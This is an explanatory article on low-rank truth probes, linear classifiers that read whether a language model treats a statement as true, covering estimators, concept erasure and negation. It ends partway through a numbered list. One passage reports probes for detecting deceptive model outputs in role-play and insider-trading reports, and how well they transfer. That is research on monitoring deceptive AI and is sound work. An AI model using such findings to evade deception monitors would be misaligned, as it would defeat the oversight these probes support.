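# Low-rank truth probes: how language models separate true from false statements, and when the separation generalises

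## Activations, probes and what "rank" means

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Training changes only the probe, not the language model. Probes are useful because a model's output can be a poor guide to what its activations encode, since language models produce common misconceptions as fluently as facts. Since 2022, researchers have found that very simple probes often succeed on the kind of statement they were trained on but often fail on other kinds. Low-rank truth probes are one proposed remedy. They reduce the thousands of numbers in an activation to a handful and classify the statement from those. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

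### From a sentence to a vector

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, first splits its input into tokens. The sentence "The city of Paris is in France." becomes roughly one token per word and one for the full stop. The transformer then looks up a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward step transforms the result, and the layer adds both contributions to the vector it received. The running total at each token is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the activation at that layer and token.

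In models that generate text from left to right, an activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so the activation at "Paris" cannot depend on "France". Only the last token's activation can depend on the whole sentence, so most researchers take their reading there. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses activations from after layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, because true and false statements were furthest apart at that layer. These activations have d = 4,096 dimensions. For a probe, the sentence about Paris is therefore a point h in a 4,096-dimensional space, and "The city of Paris is in Poland." is another point in the same space.

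Because both sentences end with a full stop, their last token is identical, and any difference between the activations at that position must come from the earlier tokens. If the text ended at "France" or "Poland", the two activations would differ partly because the words differ, whatever the model had computed about geography. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the effect of the full stop on pairs of sentences that differ in one content word. With the full stop, the raw token vectors, before any layer has acted, carried no information about truth. Without it, they separated true from false slightly better than chance on average across six models, which can only reflect the identity of the final word.

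### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled statements through the model and saves one activation for each. The result is a list of pairs (hᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A linear probe then estimates

p(true | h) = σ(wᵀh + b),

where w is a vector of d weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity wᵀh is just a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Logistic regression, the commonest way of training such a probe, chooses the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability. (A simpler choice for w is the mean difference, the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones.)

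The points where wᵀh + b = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat surface with predicted truths on one side and predicted falsehoods on the other. The vector w is perpendicular to that surface. If true statements score higher than false ones along w, w is a truth direction. Many different directions can meet this condition on the same data.

Most of this work uses "truth" in a narrow sense. Marks and Tegmark (2023), who wrote much of the test material that later papers reuse, restrict it in *The Geometry of Truth* to the factuality of simple declarative statements. It does not cover whether a speaker is being deceptive or whether an answer follows instructions. They also concede that uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

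The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two true statements score 2.1 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.9 and −1.3. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe has the order backwards, so reversing the sign of w would make it an excellent probe. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so b doesn't affect it. Accuracy, the share of statements on the correct side of the boundary, does depend on b, so a probe with a good direction can still have poor accuracy on new material because its threshold is wrong for that material.

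Transfer is a probe's performance on kinds of data it was not trained on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Their probe used the outputs of attention heads, the separate units of the attention step, instead of the residual stream. It classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA examples correctly, but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

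### The first truth probes

Two papers opened the subject. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without any truth labels. It pairs each yes/no question with both answers and looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident probabilities that add up to one. It averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used labels to train a small non-linear network with three hidden layers on five topics, such as cities and chemical elements. Tested on a sixth topic, the network averaged 71% accuracy with one model and 83% with another. According to Bürger and colleagues, Levinstein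 and Herrmann found that this network failed on statements containing "not", and concluded that it had learned something that merely accompanied truth in its training data. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the feature contrast-consistent search picks out need not be knowledge, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from that problem.

Bürger and colleagues had 1,496 statements about the locations of cities, and activations with 4,096 dimensions. When there are fewer points than dimensions, a hyperplane can generally separate the points under any labelling, even a random one. Success on the training statements is therefore almost no evidence of which direction the probe has found. Held-out statements from the same dataset are a better test, but a probe could still pass it by using a cue that tracks truth only in that dataset.

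### What rank restricts

A rank-k probe has the form g(Pᵀh), where P is a d × k matrix whose columns are directions in activation space and g is a classifier. Multiplying by Pᵀ replaces the d numbers in h with k numbers, the positions of h along those directions, and g uses only those k numbers. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* is close to a rank-2 probe. It measures each activation along one direction for truth and one for polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated), rescales the truth measurement for the length of the statement, and fits logistic regression to the two numbers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a similar two-dimensional probe, Truth2D, to test whether restricting a probe to a fixed plane stops it from overfitting to surface phrasing.

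It is tempting to suppose that a rank-2 probe produces two scores, or that a full probe draws on 4,096 separate judgements. Neither is so. If g is linear, it has the form g(z) = σ(vᵀz + b) for some vector v of k weights, and then

g(Pᵀh) = σ(vᵀPᵀh + b) = σ((Pv)ᵀh + b).

This is an ordinary linear probe with w = Pv. At any rank, a linear probe for a yes/no label has one direction and gives one score, but the rank limits where that direction can lie. With k = 2 and columns p₁ and p₂, w = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂, so w lies in the plane spanned by the two columns. Training then sets two weights, compared with 4,096 for a full probe on Llama-3-8B. With k = 1, training sets little more than a sign, a scale and a threshold. With k = d and linearly independent columns, w can point in any direction.

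If training could choose P and v together freely to fit the same labels under the same objective, the rank restriction would have no effect even at k = 1, because any w can serve as the single column of P. A low-rank linear probe differs from a full one only if P comes from another source or is chosen by another criterion. One option is to use principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, which require no labels. Another is partial least squares, which orders directions by their covariance with the labels. A researcher can also estimate directions from many topics at once and then hold them fixed. Any claim about low-rank probes therefore depends mostly on how P is chosen and rather little on k alone.

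A logistic regression probe on the full activation still uses a single direction, so its advantage over a probe on the dominant axis does not show that separating true from false sentences takes more than one number. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, Vicidomini obtained an AUROC of 0.938 from the dominant direction among the differences between true and false sentences, and 0.989 from logistic regression on the full activation. Vicidomini takes gaps of this sort as a measure of how many dimensions truth occupies, but the gap shows only that the dominant direction was not the best one available, and perhaps that the best one mixes several components.

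If the classifier g is non-linear and can multiply its inputs together or bend its boundary, no single w summarises the probe, and k limits how complicated the boundary can be. *Beyond Liars' Bench* also describes a quadratic probe, whose score contains a term hᵀWh with W restricted or of low rank. The rank of W is the number of directions along which that probe's boundary can curve, which is different from the k in g(Pᵀh).

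### Four meanings of "low-dimensional"

The claim that truth is low-dimensional has at least four meanings in this literature. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a study of 11 models, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) are unusually careful to distinguish three kinds of dimension.

The weakest claim is that one direction is enough to classify. By the argument above, any linear probe that works establishes this for the data it works on. Their probes reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 on TruthfulQA, so in each of those models some direction separates that dataset's correct answers from its incorrect ones fairly well, though the direction may be different for another dataset.

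A stronger claim is that a few directions hold all the information about truth that a probe could read. This can be tested by deleting those directions and training a new probe on what remains. When Bürger and colleagues deleted their two truth directions, a new linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth within a single topic. One direction can therefore classify well while others carry overlapping information. If the new probe fails, that still doesn't show how many dimensions the representation has. Cho and colleagues point out that removing one suitably chosen direction is in theory always enough to stop linear probes from predicting a yes/no label, whether the representation has one dimension or eight. They varied the number of partial least squares directions available to a probe and found that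 performance peaked at between two and eight. This identifies the most useful subspace for a given number of labels, but not whether the remaining dimensions also hold information about truth.

Sometimes the claim is that the activations themselves vary in few dimensions, whatever they encode. Cho and colleagues estimated this number from the distances between neighbouring points, without using the truth labels, and got 8 to 12 dimensions at the layer where probes worked best. The estimate covers all the variation among the points, including variation in subject matter and wording. It does not imply that a matrix P with 12 columns would capture that variation, because a curved shape can extend into more dimensions than it has itself, just as a coiled spring is a one-dimensional curve that does not fit in a flat plane.

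The last, causal claim is that intervening in a few dimensions changes what the model does. Cho and colleagues swapped a few coordinates between correct and incorrect examples in five models, and put the number of dimensions at no more than five.

None of these claims implies the others. Truth could lie along one direction even if the activations vary along hundreds. It could also be detectable along fifty directions, any one of which would be enough to classify statements as true or false. And a direction could predict truth perfectly without the model using it.

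### The argument for low rank

The hope behind low-rank truth probes rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A model represents truth in a few dimensions.
2. The same few dimensions serve many topics.
3. Cues that track truth only within one topic lie outside those dimensions.

If all three hold, a probe restricted to the shared dimensions cannot fit the topic-specific cues, even if they work well on its training data, so it should transfer better than a probe that can use the whole activation.

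There is some reason to expect the kind of representation the first two premises describe. True statements tend to appear in text alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern alone can produce a linear truth subspace in a one-layer toy transformer, because tracking truth helps to predict the text that follows. A signal that helps with prediction in this way would plausibly do so on any topic. The toy model shows one way such a subspace could arise, and the paper reports a matching pattern in pretrained models.

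The third premise is easier to overlook. "Paris" and "France" occur together more often than "Paris" and "Poland", a cue that Marks and Tegmark call "close association". In a set of affirmative sentences about cities, a probe could score well by detecting association alone, but the cue would mislead it on "The city of Paris is not in France." Restricting the probe to low rank excludes this cue if association has its own direction, well away from the truth subspace, but not if the two overlap.

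Low rank also doesn't help a probe generalise if its few dimensions are the wrong ones. Cho and colleagues restricted probes to five dimensions chosen using only TruthfulQA, and the average AUROC on three other question-answering datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. The probes did not use a subspace common to the datasets, and a single dataset gives no obvious way to tell which of its directions are common.

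The same difficulty arises in detecting deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-playing scenarios and tested them on reports of insider trading. A probe on the full activation reached an AUROC of 0.706. A probe trained on the same role-playing data but restricted to about 15 selected principal components reached 0.929, so a small subspace that transfers does exist in this case. But they selected those components using labelled examples from the insider trading data, which would not be available for unfamiliar material. When they instead chose the same number of components by how much the activations varied along them, the result fell far short of 0.929. Choosing the components that the role-playing probe relied on most did about as well as using the full activation.

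## Estimating a single truth direction

The simplest low-rank probe has k = 1, so its performance depends heavily on how a researcher estimates that one direction. The three standard estimators can give quite different directions on the same data, which affects how well a probe transfers and what researchers can conclude about how many dimensions truth takes up.

### Three estimators

Write μ₁ for the average activation of the true training statements and μ₀ for that of the false ones. The mean difference is

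δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

It needs no optimisation and has only d numbers to estimate. But it ignores how activations vary among statements that share a truth value.

Linear discriminant analysis takes that variation into account. Suppose the activations of true statements follow a normal distribution centred on μ₁, those of false statements follow one centred on μ₀, and both have the same within-class covariance Σ, a d × d matrix that records how each pair of coordinates varies together. If true and false statements are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a statement is true:

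log [p(true | h) / p(false | h)] = −½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀).

When the brackets are multiplied out, the two terms in hᵀΣ⁻¹h cancel, because both classes share Σ. What remains is δᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant. The best probe under these assumptions is therefore linear, with

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Multiplying δ by Σ⁻¹ lowers the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. It leaves the direction of δ unchanged if this variation is equally strong in every direction or, more generally, if δ is an eigenvector of Σ.

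Regularised logistic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the two classes. It chooses w and b to minimise

(total logistic loss on the training statements) + λ‖w‖²,

where the penalty λ keeps the weights small. Without a penalty, the weights would grow without limit whenever some hyperplane separates the training data perfectly.

The three estimators are related through the size of the penalty, λ. If λ is very large, w stays close to zero and points along δ. If λ is small and the data are plentiful and normally distributed as above, w points along Σ⁻¹δ, as Marks and Tegmark prove. If λ is small but the training data are perfectly separable, w approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which depends only on the few statements nearest the boundary.

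### A two-dimensional example

Imagine activations with two coordinates, each with variance 1 among statements of the same truth value. True statements average (0.7, 0) and false ones (−0.7, 0), so δ = (1.4, 0). The second coordinate might reflect how formal the wording is. It has the same average for true and false statements, so on its own it is useless for telling them apart. But suppose formality also affects the first coordinate, so that the two have a correlation of 0.8. Then Σ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 off it, and

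Σ⁻¹δ = (1.4 / 0.36) × (1, −0.8).

This direction lies 39 degrees away from δ. Projecting onto it subtracts the noise in the first coordinate, as estimated from the second. For example, a false statement in very formal wording might lie at (0.5, 1.5). Projecting onto δ misclassifies it as true, because 0.5 is positive. The discriminant score is proportional to 0.5 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.7, which correctly classifies the statement as false.

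If the two classes are normally distributed with a shared covariance Σ and means that differ by δ, the AUROC of a direction w is Φ(wᵀδ / √(2wᵀΣw)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In this example, the AUROC is 0.84 for δ and 0.95 for Σ⁻¹δ, so using a coordinate that has no information about truth on its own can raise the AUROC by 0.11.

The gain lasts only while the noise correlation stays similar. Suppose that in a new dataset truth shifts the activations exactly as before, but the correlation is −0.8. The old discriminant direction adds noise instead of cancelling it, and its AUROC falls to 0.72, while δ still gets 0.84. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark apply Σ⁻¹ only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and otherwise use δ alone.

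They also argue that δ is the better guess at how a model represents truth. In the example, changing a false statement into a true one moves the average activation along the first coordinate and nowhere else. That is δ. The direction (1, −0.8) is good for reading truth off an activation, but truth does not move activations that way. (In most of their causal experiments, shifting activations along δ also changed the models' answers more than shifting them along the other probes' directions.)

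### The 2023 starting point

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets so that little except truth would vary within each one. One set follows the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with a true and a false version for each city of more than 500,000 people. They drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, because otherwise statements ending in "China" would have been disproportionately true and a probe could have learned the names of countries instead of truth. Another set translates Spanish words, and two more compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, with 1,980 "larger than" statements and 1,980 "smaller than" statements. Further sets negate the city and Spanish statements, or join two city statements with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they adapted three messier collections: 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 common claims and 31,960 statements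 of factual recall.

True sentences are often also more probable, so a probe that seems to detect truth might only detect probability. The negated statements help separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Truth and log-probability had a correlation of −0.89 across the negated Spanish statements, against 0.95 across the affirmative ones. As a further control, probes were trained on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some of the sets where truth and probability diverge, so the truth probes were not simply detecting probability.

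*The Geometry of Truth* plots each dataset along its top two principal components before training any probes. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, true and false statements formed separate groups, partly because the datasets were designed to vary in little besides truth. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so a direction taken from one set would tend to rank the other's false statements above its true ones. In the 70B model, the two sets shared a direction. In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

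The transfer results were still encouraging, because numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common apart from truth. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the two larger models, whether the probe was δ, logistic regression or contrast-consistent search. Averaged over all the test sets, δ did about as well as the other methods in the larger models, but worse in the 7B model. δ takes the least compute to estimate, and it looked good enough for simple statements in one family of models.

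### What the mean difference leaves out

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by using δ. They tested three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on three datasets of factual and hallucinated responses: TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). The models read the responses supplied with the datasets and did not generate their own. Each score is an average over the nine model-dataset pairs, measured on examples held out from training.

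| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection on δ | 0.834 |
| δ plus four further dimensions | 0.891 |
| Discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, with penalty | 0.952 |
| Any of the nine after removing δ (average) | 0.499 |

Five dimensions chosen by partial least squares gave 0.941 instead of 0.891, so the choice of dimensions to add to δ matters a good deal. The paper calls the difference between 0.834 and 0.952 the "Fisher LDA gap". The name is confusing because Fisher's discriminant is Σ⁻¹δ, but the 0.834 comes from δ itself.

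Shrinkage discriminant analysis closes 73% of that gap: (0.920 − 0.834) / (0.952 − 0.834). It starts from the same δ and only reweights it with an estimate of Σ. Most of δ's shortfall therefore comes from correlated noise, as in the two-dimensional example, rather than from a curved boundary that a linear probe cannot follow. A small neural network scored within 0.002 of penalised logistic regression in all nine combinations, which supports this conclusion.

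The shrinkage is needed because Σ is very hard to estimate. With d = 4,096, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The training share of TruthfulQA, four fifths of the dataset, has about 3,300 examples. That is fewer than the number of dimensions, so the sample covariance has no inverse. HaluEval leaves 16,000 training examples, roughly four per dimension, so an inverse exists but is unreliable. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a result from random matrix theory. Even if every eigenvalue of the true covariance were 1, those of the sample covariance would spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², which is 0.25 to 2.25 when n = 4d. Inversion turns 0.25 into a weight of 4, so the largest weights fall on the directions whose noise the sample underestimates most.

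Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with

(1 − α)S + αcI,

where c is the average variance and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is the full correction, and at α = 1 it gives back δ. The penalty in logistic regression has a similar effect. When Lee and colleagues instead rescaled the activations to have equal variance in every direction, which amplifies the poorly estimated ones, penalised logistic regression fell to 0.790. That is worse than δ with no correction. They leave open what explains the last 0.032 between shrinkage discriminant analysis and logistic regression. The activations were not normally distributed in any of the nine combinations, which may be part of it.

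If estimation error is the obstacle, enough data should make shrinkage unnecessary. Bhandari and colleagues tested this on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Increasing the training set from 20,000 to 1.22 million examples raised the AUROC of discriminant analysis by 0.054 for Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.033 for Qwen2.5-3B. With the larger training set, shrinkage changed the result by at most 0.010. The correction still mattered. On validation data, δ alone reached 0.54 to 0.66, compared with 0.66 to 0.77 for discriminant analysis.

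These results support the diagnosis so far, but a small neural network still beat discriminant analysis by 0.05 to 0.10, unlike in the earlier study. This may be because of the labels. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. A neural network can combine "the answer is right" with "the word is True" by itself, whereas a linear probe succeeds only if the language model has already combined them. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their network may be doing this.

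Their transfer results are also inconclusive on whether δ transfers better than Σ⁻¹δ, as the two-dimensional example suggests it would. They trained on trivia questions and tested on two other question sets. δ scored higher than discriminant analysis on both sets with Qwen2.5-3B (0.67 against 0.64, and 0.67 against 0.60), but lower on both with the other two models.

A more basic problem for transfer is that δ changes from one dataset to another. Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA by question category and found that the mean differences from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The average similarity between datasets was 0.12. In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a δ estimated from TruthfulQA's ready-made answers scored 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself. The high scores in the table come from directions fitted separately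 to each dataset.

### Why removing δ cannot count dimensions

The 0.499 in the table looks like strong evidence that truth is one-dimensional: take away a single direction and nothing is left. Lee and colleagues themselves say only that δ is necessary. In fact the number could hardly have come out otherwise. As Cho and colleagues noted, deleting one suitable direction always defeats linear probes for a yes/no label, and δ is such a direction. To remove it is to replace each activation h with

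h′ = h − (δᵀh / δᵀδ) δ.

Applied to the two class means, this gives

μ₁′ − μ₀′ = δ − (δᵀδ / δᵀδ) δ = 0.

The class means of h′ are now equal for any dataset, so for every w, the average score wᵀh′ is the same for true statements as for false ones.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that the class means are equal if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant, for any convex loss, including the logistic one. Equal means are sufficient because, by Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a class's predictions is at least the loss at their average. When the class means are equal, the average prediction is the same for both classes, so a constant set to that value does at least as well as the probe.

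He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a fitted probe must then score 0.5 "by construction" on the data used to estimate δ. Lee and colleagues estimated δ on training data and tested on held-out data, so they got 0.499 rather than exactly 0.5.

None of this depends on how many dimensions carried the signal. Suppose truth takes up two dimensions, shifting the activations of statements about cities by 4 units along one axis and those of statements about chemistry by 4 units along a perpendicular axis, with noise of variance 1 along each. If the two topics are equally common, the pooled mean difference is δ = (2, 2). Removing it leaves one axis, along which truth shifts statements about cities by 2.8 units in one direction and statements about chemistry by 2.8 units in the other. These shifts cancel over the whole dataset, so linear probes are at chance. A new probe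 trained and tested on either topic alone would still reach an AUROC of 0.98.

He and colleagues found this kind of residue in vision models. After they erased an attribute from representations of face photographs and chest X-rays, linear probes could still detect it among images that shared a second label.

The number of directions that must be removed to erase a property depends on how many classes it has. A property with m classes has m means, and removing m − 1 directions is enough to make them all equal. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech by removing 17 dimensions.

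A linear probe can sometimes still separate the classes, because the theorem is about average loss, not ranking. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class. If nine true statements in ten score 1, the tenth scores −9 and every false statement scores 0, the class means are equal, but a true statement still scores higher than a false one 90% of the time. Nothing in Lee and colleagues' results suggests outliers on that scale.

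Lee and colleagues also give the collapse to 0.499 as one reason for thinking that the signal is not superficial. The same algebra undermines this reason, because a probe that detected only the length of the answer would collapse in the same way.

The number of dimensions a property appears to occupy usually differs greatly depending on whether the experimenter removes δ or a trained classifier's direction. *Null It Out* (2020) repeatedly trains a linear classifier, deletes its direction and trains another, because a single deletion often leaves the property readable. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that this procedure took 10 to 15 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings, while deleting the mean difference δ once was enough. After Bürger and colleagues deleted two truth directions, a new probe could still classify statements about cities. By the theorem, the mean difference for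 those statements cannot have lain entirely within the deleted plane.

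## Negation, and why one direction can fail

Inserting "not" into a simple statement reverses its truth value and changes little else, so negation is an easy way to check whether a probe has found truth or something correlated with it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) applied this check to Azaria and Mitchell's method. Levinstein and Herrmann trained the same kind of small neural network on activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30b, an open Meta model with 60 layers. Probes trained on affirmative statements about other topics correctly classified 81% to 83% of affirmative scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

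An accuracy that far below 50% is informative. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might have learned in place of truth, including "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would label every negated statement false. About half of the negated statements were true, so it would be right about half the time. To score 37%, a probe must get negated statements backwards more often than not. (The effect was weaker for negated statements about companies, where accuracy ranged from 43% to 56%.)

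Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the affirmative data, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They took this as further evidence that the original probes had not found truth. But the affirmative datasets contained about 16,000 statements, so negated statements made up only about 3% of the new training set, which may have been too few.

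### A second truth direction

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with a model of how truth and polarity combine. They approximate the activation of a statement from dataset i as

h ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. μᵢ is the average activation of the dataset. Affirmative and negated statements about cities form separate datasets with separate averages, so μᵢ accounts for any shift that "not" causes regardless of truth. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but towards the false ones when they are negated.

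Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P = (1, 2), because the activations of true and false affirmative statements differ along that direction. The table shows the result of applying this probe to negated statements.

| Statement | τ | p | h − μᵢ | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
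| Paris is in Poland. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Poland. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative direction classifies the first two statements correctly but labels the last two the wrong way round. The general direction classifies all four correctly, though with a smaller margin on the affirmative ones.

More generally, a negated truth lies at t_G − t_P, so its score along the affirmative direction is

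(t_G + t_P)ᵀ(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

The probe therefore reverses on negated statements exactly when t_P is longer than t_G, whatever the angle between them, because the cross terms cancel. When the lengths are equal, the probe is at chance on these statements. When t_P is shorter, the probe still works but with a smaller margin. The formula assumes that the probe uses the mean difference. The same result holds for linear discriminant analysis if the lengths are measured relative to the within-class covariance.

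Different models can therefore fail to different degrees for the same reason. In Llama-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that the affirmative direction did not accurately separate negated truths from negated falsehoods. Vicidomini tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, with each fact in all four combinations of truth and polarity, and found that the affirmative direction almost completely reversed the ranking of negated truths and falsehoods. Its AUROC was 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on negated ones. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415. By the formula above, a negative value means that t_P is longer than t_G. If the two are orthogonal, t_P is about 1.6 times as long.

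*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise emphasises the language model. It questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion, hypothesising that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. To test this, the paper trains four kinds of probe on affirmative statements from six topics and tests them on the negated versions, in Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. More capable models had more consistent truth directions, particularly under negation. In the terms used here, t_P may be short relative to t_G in some models and long in others, and no probe can fully compensate for this if the training data contain no negations.

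### What the polarity-sensitive direction might be

The product τp is +1 if the statement is true once any "not" is removed. Both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" therefore have τp = +1. So t_P tracks whether the statement is true without its negation, while t_G tracks the truth of the whole sentence.

Inserting "not" does not remove the association between "Paris" and "France", so this association follows the same pattern as t_P. Some or all of t_P could therefore reflect association instead of a second form of truth. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along t_G but not along t_P. They attribute this to the model treating these comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated. But the result would also make sense if t_P reflected association, since the two numbers in a true comparison are presumably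 no more closely associated than those in a false one.

The comparisons are also the reason to describe the plane with t_G and t_P. An affirmative and a negated truth direction would span the same plane, but a classifier built on them would first have to classify every statement as affirmative or negated, and the comparisons seem to be neither.

### Why it takes two dimensions to find one

In purely affirmative data, p is always +1, and the model reduces to h ≈ μᵢ + τ(t_G + t_P), so the data depend only on the sum of the two directions. For example, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2) fit exactly as well as t_G = (3, 1) and t_P = (−2, 1), because both pairs sum to (1, 2). Affirmative statements alone therefore cannot determine t_G, however many there are. With negated statements as well, a researcher can estimate both t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, and average them to get t_G.

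Bürger and colleagues estimate both vectors at once by least squares, after subtracting each dataset's average. If truth and polarity are evenly balanced, the solution for t_G is half the mean difference between true and false statements. In that case, the estimator is the simplest one from the previous section, applied to better chosen data.

Balance matters if the researcher fits only one direction. Let q be the share of affirmative statements. The fitted direction is then

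t_G + (2q − 1) t_P.

At q = 0.5 the second term vanishes. At q = 0.75 the direction in the example is (1, 1), which still gives a negated truth a score of −1. The reversal disappears only when q, the affirmative share, falls below 0.625. Fitting t_P alongside t_G avoids the problem because t_P captures the part of the difference that depends on polarity. Levinstein and Herrmann's second training set had a q of about 0.97. The formula does not apply exactly to their non-linear probes, but it makes the modest improvement less surprising.

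A linear probe that already uses t_G gains nothing from t_P, because any weight on t_P helps with one polarity and hurts with the other. A classifier that first identified the polarity could do better by scoring affirmative statements along (1, 2) and negated ones along (1, −2). In the example, the gap between true and false statements would then be 2.2 times as wide as along t_G, for directions of equal length. Bürger and colleagues expect a real gain from using both dimensions, especially in Gemma-7B, but this would require a reliable estimate of polarity.

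Contrast-consistent search offers a way to find t_G without truth labels. After centring, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" lie at (1, 2) and (−1, 2). They have opposite scores along t_G and the same score along t_P, so requiring their probabilities to add up to one favours t_G. But a probe can also meet that requirement by detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by normalising the two halves of the pairs separately, which leaves a linear probe little information for detecting "not". The networks with a hidden layer that Levinstein and Herrmann trained could still detect it. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and their accuracy on truth was 55%.

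The two directions also matter for choosing a low-rank subspace without labels. Vicidomini found that the dominant direction among differences between true and false sentences of both polarities had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G, so a rank-1 probe built on it would have been close to useless on mixed data. In Llama-3-8B the order was reversed. Bürger and colleagues averaged the centred activations of true and false statements in each dataset and found that the first principal component of these averages had a similarity of 0.87 with t_G and the second 0.93 with t_P. Keeping two components would include most of t_G in either model, but keeping only one could miss most of it.

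In Llama-3-8B, the plane's two components explained only just over 60% of the variance in the averages. Some of the rest may be sampling noise, and some presumably comes from topic-specific features. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no third large component. But after Bürger and colleagues deleted the plane, a direction trained on data that included conjunctions could still separate true from false conjunctions and disjunctions, so these statements have some truth-related structure of their own.

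### From the general direction to a classifier

The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this analysis is called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It uses equal numbers of statements from each topic and polarity, so that no topic's own cues dominate, and training has four steps:

1. Estimate t_G by the least-squares fit above.
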